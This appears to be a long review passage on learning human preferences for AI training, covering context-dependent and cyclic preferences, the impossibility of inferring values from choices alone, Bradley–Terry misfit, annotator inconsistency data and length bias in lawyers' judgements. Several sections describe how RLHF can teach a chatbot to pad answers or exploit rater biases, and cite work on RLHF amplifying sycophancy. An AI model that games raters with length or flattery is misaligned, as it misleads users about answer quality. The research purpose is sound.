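Where preferences are indeterminate, judgments about what people want tend to rest on somebody else's values. In Thoma's two examples, writers on nudging usually presume that people really prefer the healthier option, and methods like the one used by the unconscious patient's doctor impose a neutral attitude to risk. Economists can leave such cases unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's framework does when choices vary with context and there is no clear mistake. Or they can resolve the inconsistency on other grounds and say openly that they are no longer measuring only what people want.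 An AI developer who used a default rule to resolve annotators' contradictions would face the same choice, and users of the finished model would probably never hear about it.

### Preferences that belong to a context

Another possibility is that a person's true preferences vary with the context. Infante and colleagues borrow an argument for this from the economist Michael Bacharach. One day Joe sees a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and another day between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". Taking the front item both times is a contradiction only if the cake at the front and the cake at the back are the same option, and decision theory can't settle whether they are.

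Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences sometimes depend on context but argues that economists can still use them to judge welfare. They have to find the source of each context effect to know whether they may correct it. This works well in easy cases. An assistant should respect the choice of a guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness and correct the error of someone who misread a label. Joe's case is harder because he chooses the cake when prominent food attracts his attention, which isn't a reason for choosing it but isn't clearly an error either.

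If each context has its own true preference, a developer can learn one ordering per context, provided the data record the context. But whoever sets the context then also sets the preference. If a manager puts the cake at the front and then gives Joe cake because he prefers it, she is satisfying a preference created mostly by her own layout. A developer who designs the annotation screen shapes annotators' preferences in the same way.

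Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, try to deal with this by letting the person judge between contexts. They treat a person as a collection of selves, one for each context, none of which has final authority. They think the person should decide after imagining how the choice looks to the other selves. In the disease problem, for example, people would see the programmes described both as lives saved and as deaths before choosing. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev don't require the final choices to be consistent.

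They also propose a way to compare situations. Let M be the set of features that influence a person's choice and K the set of features she knows about. One situation is better than another if its M \ K, the set of features that influence her without her knowledge, is a proper subset of the other's. If a diner takes the cake partly because it is at the front, without noticing this influence, telling him improves his situation, whichever dessert he then chooses. The rule can't compare two situations if neither set of hidden influences contains the other, as when people in one don't know how addictive sugar is and people in the other don't notice the marketing.

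Knowing about an influence may not be enough to escape it, either. Leong found no sign that students reacted less to the wording when told that a computer had picked it at random. Seeing both versions of a question probably helps people more than hearing that wording matters, because they can then compare their own answers.

### What a learner could do for the flat hunter

An assistant would help the woman with the three flats differently under each position. If she has one true ordering and her cycle is an error, the assistant should look for that ordering. Asking her to compare the same flats again would only reproduce the cycle, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as which flats she has been happy to stay in.

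If Thoma is right, the assistant should keep all three orderings and act only where they agree. Suppose a fourth flat is medium-sized and far from nature, like D, but has a longer commute. D is better whichever feature counts double, so the assistant can rule out the fourth flat without knowing which ordering is right. It should show her C, D and E and leave the decision to her. A developer could build this with several reward models, one for each ordering, but not with a single score.

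If she has preferences only within particular contexts, the assistant could learn that after a bad journey she cares most about the commute, and that she cares most about nature when the estate agent's office has landscape photographs on the wall. It could then predict her choice on any given day. That might be enough for choosing a dessert, but it may not be enough for choosing a flat, because she will live there long after she has forgotten the journey and the photographs.

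If she has no ordering to learn until she decides, the assistant should show her that her three choices form a cycle, point out what may have influenced them, and wait. Once she settles on an ordering, the assistant can act on it, at least for this decision. This is practical for one person choosing a flat, but much less so for a developer with thousands of annotators.

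## Mathematical results on inferring values from imperfect choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no algorithm can work out which of people's choices were mistakes from the choices alone, however many it has. The algorithm also needs an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. This matters to a developer with thousands of annotators, who can't go through every contradictory answer with the person who gave it and would find it much easier to have an algorithm identify the mistakes.

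### Four explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner is the process, including any biases and slips, that turns those wants into behaviour. A planner and a reward function explain a person if they produce exactly what the person does.

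Suppose Omar puts sugar in his tea every morning for a year, except for one morning when he puts in salt. At least four explanations fit:

| What Omar wants | How he acts on it | What an assistant should give him |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet tea | He picks what he wants but once mixed up the jars | Sugar every morning |
| Whatever he does at the time | He always picks what he wants most | Sugar, and salt on that one morning |
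| The opposite of whatever he does | He always picks what he wants least | Anything but sugar |
| Nothing | He follows a routine that has nothing to do with his wants | It makes no difference |

Watching Omar for longer wouldn't help, because the explanations fit equally well even if the learner already knows what he would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Asking him wouldn't help either, because answering is also an action, and someone who always does what he least wants to do would give the answer he least wants to give.

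For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So a person's behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

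### Why simpler explanations are no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Omar must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. "He wants whatever he does" and "he wants nothing and just does this" each add only about one line to that program, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be.

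The sensible explanation must also specify which of Omar's actions were slips, how often he makes them and in what circumstances. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are therefore longer than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

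They do prove that a sensible explanation has a rival of about the same length. If we reverse everything Omar wants and have him aim for the worst outcome instead of the best, his behaviour stays the same and the explanation grows by only a few symbols. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation was much shorter than its rival, but only by building the answer into the language. Counting the time a program takes to run, as well as its length, doesn't solve the problem either.

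### The noise and ecological replies as assumptions

People regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't establish them. The noise reply and the ecological reply each include an assumption of this kind.

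The noise explanation assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer and make random errors. Inferring preferences from choices depends on this assumption. If Nora ranks three options x, y, z and errs on 20 percent of her choices, someone with the opposite ranking and an 80 percent error rate would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The true-and-error model excludes that possibility by requiring error rates below one half, which is a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

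The Bradley–Terry model assumes that how often people choose the lower-scored of two options depends on the gap between the scores. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows what can be inferred from a weaker assumption. If we know only that a person learns, so that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, her behaviour reveals her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others.

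The ecological reply assumes that the planner works well in some environment. One version treats biases as optimal for our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to carry out, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. When sugar was scarce, eating it whenever it was available probably helped our ancestors survive and have children. A developer who explained Omar's habit this way would wrongly infer that he wants descendants and drinks sweet tea as a means to them, when he just wanted the tea.

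Resource rationality avoids this swap because it assumes that people use their limited time and attention well in pursuit of their own goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building this assumption into the models that AI systems use to infer what people want, and they think it may solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Suppose a commuter always takes a familiar 30-minute route, although a map would show her one that takes 25 minutes. Under a model that allows only random slips, her choice would suggest that she likes the longer route. Under a resource-rational model, it could also suggest that looking for a better route wasn't worth the trouble. Showing her both routes, so that she doesn't have to search, would help to distinguish these explanations.

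Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. The petrol experiment supports this.

Resource rationality rules out two of the absurd explanations of Omar. Always choosing the worst option is a poor use of anyone's resources, and a man who wanted nothing wouldn't bother to make tea. But it doesn't rule out "he wants whatever he does", since a man who always gets what he wants is using his resources very well. Excluding that explanation takes a second assumption about the wants themselves, such as that they don't change for a single morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, an unrestricted model could explain it by assuming that she values exactly that sequence. They suggest treating wants that are very hard to compute as less plausible. This helps in some cases, but it doesn't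 exclude a fleeting taste for salt, which is easy to compute.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that psychology and machine learning can improve models of human behaviour but will never make them free of error. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very mild error in such a model can lead to a very large error in the inferred values.

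A constructed example shows how this could happen in ordinary RLHF. A rater compares an accurate answer with a longer, inaccurate one. Given time to check the facts, she would favour the accurate answer by 1 logit, the unit of Bradley–Terry scores, and pick it 73 percent of the time. But the inaccurate answer's length makes it look thorough, which adds 1.5 logits to its score. This puts it 0.5 logits ahead, so she picks the accurate answer only 38 percent of the time.

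Collecting more of her answers makes their majority less likely to favour the accurate response. The majority favours it only about 20 percent of the time with 11 answers and less than 1 percent of the time with 101. For Nora, 11 repetitions gave the right answer 99 percent of the time. The estimated gap converges on −0.5, while the true gap is +1.

Training can then exaggerate the error. In RLHF, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to the starting model's chance of giving it multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and λ is 0.25, the model trained on the rater's choices gives the accurate answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if the scores were correct. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*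 (2026) analyses this effect by splitting the score into a true part and a spurious part. It includes an example in which RLHF makes acceptable answers rarer even though the reward model looked accurate in training.

A developer can't detect the problem from the choices alone. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who have limited attention with the formula

log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + β × Δ

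Here Δ is how much better the first answer is on careful reflection, β is how much of that difference the rater notices, and η is the pull of things like length, format or the order of the answers. These three situations all lead the rater to choose the accurate answer 38 percent of the time:

| True advantage of the accurate answer (Δ) | Share the rater notices (β) | Pull of length (η) | Log-odds |
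|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first two cases, the developer should train the model to give the accurate answer. In the third, the rater slightly prefers the other answer. Xing proves that comparison data can't generally separate the three quantities, however the developer analyses it.

The developer could also change the lengths. If the accurate answer were the longer one, the rater would pick it 92 percent of the time, and if the two were equally long, 73 percent. These rates are enough to measure the effect of length, but they don't show whether it is a bias or a preference, because some people do want longer answers. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the developer can't avoid deciding which it is, perhaps after asking the rater.

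Xing also points out that a 50–50 split can mean either that two responses are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see, such as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle error. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality. The number of comparisons needed to tell which response is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²), so a rater with a tenth of the sensitivity β has to make about a hundred times as many. Helping her notice the difference may be more efficient than collecting the extra comparisons.

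### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can distort the scores even if the rater favours the better answer in every pair. Suppose she compares three answers to a question about a medicine. Answer A is detailed and gives the right dose near the end. Answer B is shorter and opens with the right dose. Answer C reads almost the same as A but gives the wrong dose.

She picks A over B 55 percent of the time because of the extra detail. She also picks A over C only 55 percent of the time, because the error is easy to miss. When she sees B beside C, the opening of B makes her check the dose in C, and she picks B 90 percent of the time. Her more frequent choice is right in all three pairs, and A beats both B and C.

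When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 135, A wins 110 and C wins 55. The model scores B about 0.36 above A and predicts that the rater would pick B over A 59 percent of the time, but she picks A 55 percent of the time. B scores higher because comparing it with C exposes C's error, which doesn't make B better than A.

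Xing gives a similar example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has one with four answers, in which people's choices lean towards one pair of answers but the fitted scores favour the other pair on average. These examples prove that such reversals are possible but don't show how often they happen. Xing also found a cyclic pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The pattern is too large to be sampling noise, and no single score can represent it. But the votes come from many different people, so the pattern could be due to disagreement between them.

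### Cycles and the limits of a single score

A larger reward model that represents each answer in more detail can't always solve the problem, and Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain why in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes a score from that list. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts: the error from information the representation discards by making different answers look the same, and the error from fitting a single score to choices that form a cycle.

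The earlier cycle, in which each of three options beats the next two times in three, is a simple case. If the representation makes all three options look alike, the reward model predicts 50–50 for each pair. Its avoidable error, measured by the logarithmic loss that RLHF uses, is 0.057 per comparison, all due to discarded information. If the representation separates the options perfectly, the best scores are still equal, so the predictions and the error stay the same, but the error now comes entirely from the cycle.

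Dong and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the cost of a cycle:

cost ≥ κC²/18

C is the sum of the log-odds around the cycle. It would be zero if a single score for each option fitted the choices. κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs, where p is the probability that one option beats the other. For the two-thirds cycle, C is 2.08 and κ is 2/9, so the lower limit is 0.053, just below the actual loss.

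Tests of the theory used synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the representation became more detailed, the error from discarded information fell and the error from cycles rose. The total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

A more detailed representation can't make the best possible score fit the same choices worse, since that score could ignore the extra detail. So where the total in the last result went up, the scores in the experiment must have fallen short of the best available. The rest of the result doesn't depend on this, and it means that greater detail can't remove the misfit caused by a cycle. The cycles in these experiments came from pooling people with different tastes, but the formula applies equally to a single person who chooses in cycles.

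### Learning without a single score

A single score for each answer can't represent a cycle, but a developer can use a general preference model instead. This model takes two answers together and predicts which one a person would choose, so it can represent any pattern of choices between pairs. The developer then has trouble deciding what the trained system should do, because no answer has the highest score.

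The usual solution, Nash learning, borrows from game theory. A policy here is a way of answering, which may involve choosing between answers at random. Raheja and Pochhi's definition of Nash learning amounts to finding a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy always exists when the set of answers is finite.

Nash learning gets the medicine example right. It always gives answer A, because A beats both of the others. In the two-thirds cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Jim's adviser, whose favourite meeting place depends on where she has been teaching, would be given a random place each time and would get her first choice only one time in three.

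When a cycle is uneven, the Nash policy can favor an answer that doesn't win the most comparisons. Suppose a person picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent and C over A 60 percent. A wins the most comparisons, so Bradley–Terry would rank it first. The Nash policy gives C two thirds of the time, and A and B a sixth each. It favors C because only C beats A, which would otherwise win too often. This policy is hard to beat in a comparison, but it may not give the person what she would most like to have.

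Nash learning drops the single score, so it does not assume that preferences are transitive, but it still assumes that people choose what they want. The rater swayed by length picks the inaccurate answer 62 percent of the time, so a Nash policy with only those two answers available would always give the inaccurate one.

### Modelling how people decide

Another approach tries to learn the planner. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) model a choice in two steps. People first simplify each feature of the options, for instance by ignoring it or noting only whether it passes a threshold. They then combine the simplified features to reach a decision.

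Cousins and colleagues tested this on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one study, 15 people saw each patient's number of dependents, expected years of life gained, alcohol consumption and criminal record. In the other, 40 people saw a partly different list. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, so disagreement between people didn't affect the results.

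The models predicted about 90 percent of choices in both studies, and logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, predicted 90 and 89 percent. The models' benefit was that they showed how each person made choices. One participant cared a lot about whether a patient had dependents but hardly at all about how many, and considered the years of life gained only if the patient had none. When Cousins and colleagues simulated people who followed known rules, the method correctly found the thresholds.

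The near tie in accuracy shows why it is hard to identify a planner from choices, since different accounts of how someone decides can predict the same decisions. The model also doesn't show whether a rule is a principle or a shortcut. The participant may believe that a parent of one child deserves a kidney as much as a parent of four, or may just have found counting tiring. But the rule is simple enough to show to the participant, who can decide whether to keep it. A developer can't do that with the millions of weights in an ordinary reward model.

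Cousins and colleagues prove that their main assumptions together give each option a single score, with choices depending on the difference between scores, although they present these assumptions as much weaker than those of classical theory. Their model can therefore describe many ways of reaching a score, but not the behavior of Birnbaum's participant 12, whose choices followed the same cycle about 95 percent of the time.

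### Evidence beyond the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann end with an example that suggests that knowing how a person reached a decision, as well as the decision itself, could help identify what they value. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so whoever holds the better cards wins. She may want to win money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her decision fits both explanations, but an observer could distinguish them by seeing whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. Doing this with people requires further assumptions about what a given process in the brain means.

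Response times and eye movements are a rough substitute. In a dataset of visual judgements, Xing found that response times gave information that single choices didn't about how much two options differed. Xing also found that where people looked swayed their choices, much as answer length does in the example above.

Developers could also intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, imagine a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results, while an AI system observes only the picks. Suppose one option works half the time, but the user mistakes 40 percent of its failures for successes, so it seems to her to work 70 percent of the time. An unbiased user with an option that really worked 70 percent of the time would behave identically, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the picks can do better than guessing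 which user made them. A developer who could check whether the option had worked could tell the two users apart.

Some biases depend on what the user already believes. With confirmation bias, the surer she is that an option works, the more readily she dismisses its failures. Biechy and colleagues show that the AI system can detect this by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user who is confident in it and has a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. The test doesn't always work for biases that don't depend on the user's beliefs. It also requires a company to give its users bad results on purpose, and it assumes the designers already know what kind of bias to look for.

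### Building in rules that people endorse

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers rely less on observed choices and build in rules that people accept on reflection. They argue that people are fairly good at saying which rules a rational person should follow but rather bad at following them, so copying people's choices would copy their mistakes. Many biases in such data, such as a tendency to agree or to pick the first option on a list, also don't shrink as the dataset grows.

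Their main example is transitivity. In a method they describe, the developer fills in whatever follows from each answer instead of asking about it. If someone prefers x to y and y to z, the developer records that she prefers x to z, so her answers can never form a cycle.

For people like Nora, this works quite well. If the developer asks her about x and y and then about y and z, the resulting order is right 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when she answers all three questions. But three answers sometimes form a cycle, which warns the developer that something is wrong. The shorter method never produces a cycle, so the developer gets no such warning in the 36 percent of cases where the order is wrong.

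Most participants in the Ohio and Bonn experiments endorsed transitivity, though some of those in Bonn later broke it deliberately. Transitivity also doesn't determine which order is right. Any transitive order stays transitive when reversed, so the rule can't distinguish what Omar wants from its opposite.

If someone has no settled order of preference, the order the method records can depend on which questions the developer happens to ask. The flat hunter prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. If the developer asks about C and D, and then about D and E, the method records the order E, D, C. If the developer asks about D and E, and then about C and E, it records C, E, D. Flat C moves from last to first only because the developer skipped a different question. Asking the skipped question would require one more answer, but it would show the developer that the preferences form a cycle.

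## What annotators' repeated ratings show

Datasets for training chatbots rarely include the extra question that would reveal a contradiction in someone's answers, because developers usually pay for each judgement once. A few let researchers compare one person's answers with each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two of these for people who had rated two nearly identical items. In PRISM, people rated how much they liked chatbots' replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply with various requests.

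Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

Both figures overstate the problem. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, people may have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, one request asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks about pupils' personal details in general. In 106 of the 240 cases, people scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

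The PRISM rate rises to 55 percent of nearly 44,000 pairs under looser pairing rules. The rate is almost the same whether the prompts are identical or only roughly alike, which suggests that most of these gaps come from something other than the prompts, such as differences between the replies.

### Scores without opinions behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the PRISM cases in which the same person had scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average gap of 35. They sorted these by hand into four types:

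| Type | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no opinion and answered because the task required it | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
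| Genuine preference | The person had a real opinion that had not settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude after finding in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. A developer can learn nothing from a non-attitude, because the person has no opinion beyond the single answer. Learning from a constructed preference requires knowing what stood out when the person formed it. Someone who misread a reply may still have an opinion that the score doesn't reflect.

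The sorting depends heavily on the researchers' view of what people can have opinions about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They treat the strong link between content and type as evidence for their categories, but part of that link exists because they used content to assign the types. The scores alone would hardly separate the two main types, whose average gaps were 36.5 and 33.1 points.

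The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have consistently thought it was fine but not known what number to give it. She may also have compared it with other text she had just read, as people did with the job candidates in Sher and McKenzie's experiment. Either way, she might reliably choose the greeting over a rude reply, and a developer could learn that by asking her to compare the two.

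The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Someone with no opinion who always clicks 50 would not be among them.

### One request in two wordings

Three of the seven pairs in PluriHarms make the same request in different words. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. The three pairs behave quite differently:

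| Request | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

More than a fifth of people changed their score for the app by over 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as the noise reply predicts. A developer who averaged the scores would reach the same verdict for either wording. For the reactor, the changes didn't cancel out, and the first wording scored 15 points higher. Hiring more annotators would not close that gap.

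It is less clear whether the gap is a mistake. The first wording is about raising reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, and the second is about getting the most power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged them equivalent. An annotator could reasonably read the first as an attempt to cause an accident and the second as a reckless way to generate electricity, in which case the wording revealed something about the person asking. That explanation seems unlikely for the annotator who scored one wording 100 and the other 0.

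### Errors that lean one way

Another result in PluriHarms is the biggest problem for the noise reply. If errors are random and cancel out, people who make more of them should give about the same scores on average as people who make fewer. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators in half by consistency and found that the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. A developer who pools everyone's scores would therefore get a more permissive standard than the more consistent annotators hold, however many people take part.

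They also simulated panels of five annotators voting on whether each request is harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent half of annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In their detailed figures, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6 percent seems to combine the two counts, and filtering out the less consistent half would by itself have flipped about 11 percent. A panel drawn from a random half of the annotators would also flip some verdicts, so part of that 11 percent may not be due to inconsistency.

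The larger difficulty is that they measured consistency without repeated ratings. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the variance of a person's scores within a theme with the variance of random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

A careful person can get a high ratio. Suppose two people score the same five requests about violence, from the mildest to the worst, and both would give exactly the same scores tomorrow. One gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If random sets of each person's scores have a variance of 1,000, the first person's ratio is 0.02 and the second's is 0.8. The second person looks far less consistent, mainly because the first person's scores are all near the top of the scale. The measure can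 therefore show a link between leniency and inconsistency even among people who never contradict themselves.

Guessing could also produce the gap. As with the lottery valuations, random answers on a bounded scale pull the average towards the middle. If careful people give a set of harmful requests an average of 80, someone who scores 44 percent of them at random will average about 67, 13 points lower. That is a lot of guessing, but less could still explain part of the gap. Comparing the two groups on harmless requests would help separate guessing from leniency, since only guessing would raise the scores there.

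Even if the lean is real, consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. An annotator who gives a rating of 90 to anything that mentions drugs is very consistent but a poor judge of which requests are dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a trained model.

### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Defenders of the noise reply could answer that the Bradley–Terry model is too simple, and that better models give each annotator a separate error rate and each question a separate difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but think the four types of answer need different treatment. They think a developer should drop non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, repair the task where people misread it, and train on genuine preferences. Treating all four as noise from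 one distribution loses the difference between an answer with no information about values and one that is informative for a particular wording. They also argue that standard noise models handle a one-sided lean badly.

A noise model can handle non-attitudes reasonably well. Someone with no opinion picks each answer about half the time, so a model with enough repeated ratings would give her answers almost no weight. If the same people saw both wordings, the model could also estimate how much a wording shifts their scores. But because of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, it couldn't determine which wording brings out the judgement that people would want served, or whether the lenient or the strict annotators have the right standard.

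Screening out unreliable people in advance doesn't look promising. Age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 annotators. The researchers also report that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

Their cheapest proposal is to repeat 5 to 8 percent of the items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. Repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but not much more. Someone who changes her answer 30 percent of the time on average could easily change it on anywhere from 2 to 10 of 20 repeats.

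### Asking the same people again

In the 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

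The closest calls changed most, which is roughly what the noise reply predicts. If every change were a slip, the error rate would be 20 percent, the same as Nora's. The real rate of reversals is probably lower, because people could also switch to "about the same". But some people may have changed their minds over the three days, and separating that from error would take a second test in one sitting. With only 75 repeats, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

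The researchers therefore fitted and tested their reward model only on pairs where people had called one answer much better, which left 291 of 821 judgements. The remaining data are cleaner, but they provide little information about close calls, where a model most needs guidance on the person's taste.

People can judge chatbot text quite consistently when they aren't asked which answer they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were, and their judgements remained stable when they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order. Because they were rating similarity, the result doesn't rule out an effect of order on preferences.

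Pooled preferences can look much steadier than individual annotators' preferences. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertisements in chatbot answers, estimates from random halves of the data nearly matched, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 out of 1. This doesn't rule out a shared bias, since if the group favours long answers, both halves will too.

### Choices that people don't recognise as someone else's

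In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if their recorded preference was wrong. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. In four of the 20, the next screen showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They pointed out the swap only 9 percent of the time.

Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences shapes them, but people's explanations are mixed evidence for this. In 21 percent of the swapped cases, people praised features of the answer they had rejected. In 34.5 percent, their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so some trace of the first preference survived even though they hadn't objected to the swap. In 35.5 percent, their reasons were too vague to tell. The experiment shows that people are bad at checking a record of their choices, but Wu leaves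 to future work whether they would have chosen differently if asked again.

Wu also reversed labels in a public preference dataset and trained small reward models on the result. Reversing a random 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned. This test is harsher than ordinary uncertainty, because someone who is unsure about a close pair will still get it right about half the time, whereas Wu made every one of those labels wrong. The comparison supports the noise reply's point that random errors do limited damage, but it also shows that errors can do much more damage when they all fall on close calls and point the same way.

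### Length as a clue to quality

Studies reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) find that annotators tend to choose the longer of two answers, and that RLHF can greatly enlarge a small preference for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds the same preference in its data but calls it modest. The preference has an obvious ecological defence, since a longer answer often does contain more of what the reader needs.

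In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare pairs of chatbot answers to 30 legal tasks. The chatbot wrote answers at three levels of quality, and the better answer was nearly always longer. Later, 12 of the lawyers judged pairs they had seen before, but with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. Across 300 such judgements, the share favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

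This is the hypothetical test from the last section for the rater swayed by length. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the excellent answer scored 0.86 above the other answer when it was longer and 0.25 below when it was shorter. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, the advantage from quality was 0.30 and the advantage from length was 0.56. But the new answers may have contained extra analysis that deserved credit, so Yang and colleagues don't treat the whole length effect as bias.

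The lawyers seem to have noticed which answer was longer but paid little attention to how much longer. In the original comparisons, they picked the better answer 64 percent of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66 percent when it was largest. That looks like one of Gigerenzer's simple rules, in which a single clue settles a hard comparison. Such a rule would work well when writers produce longer documents because they have more to say.

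Training can make length a worthless clue. When a developer rewards a chatbot for answers that people choose, the chatbot benefits from writing longer answers even if they contain nothing more, much as the shopkeeper benefits from placing a decoy. The lawyers' rule would then be a sensible adaptation to documents written by colleagues but a poor guide to a chatbot trained on the lawyers' own choices. Ignoring length altogether can also be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods of removing its influence that made reward models worse at predicting preferences and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

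### What raters believe about the system

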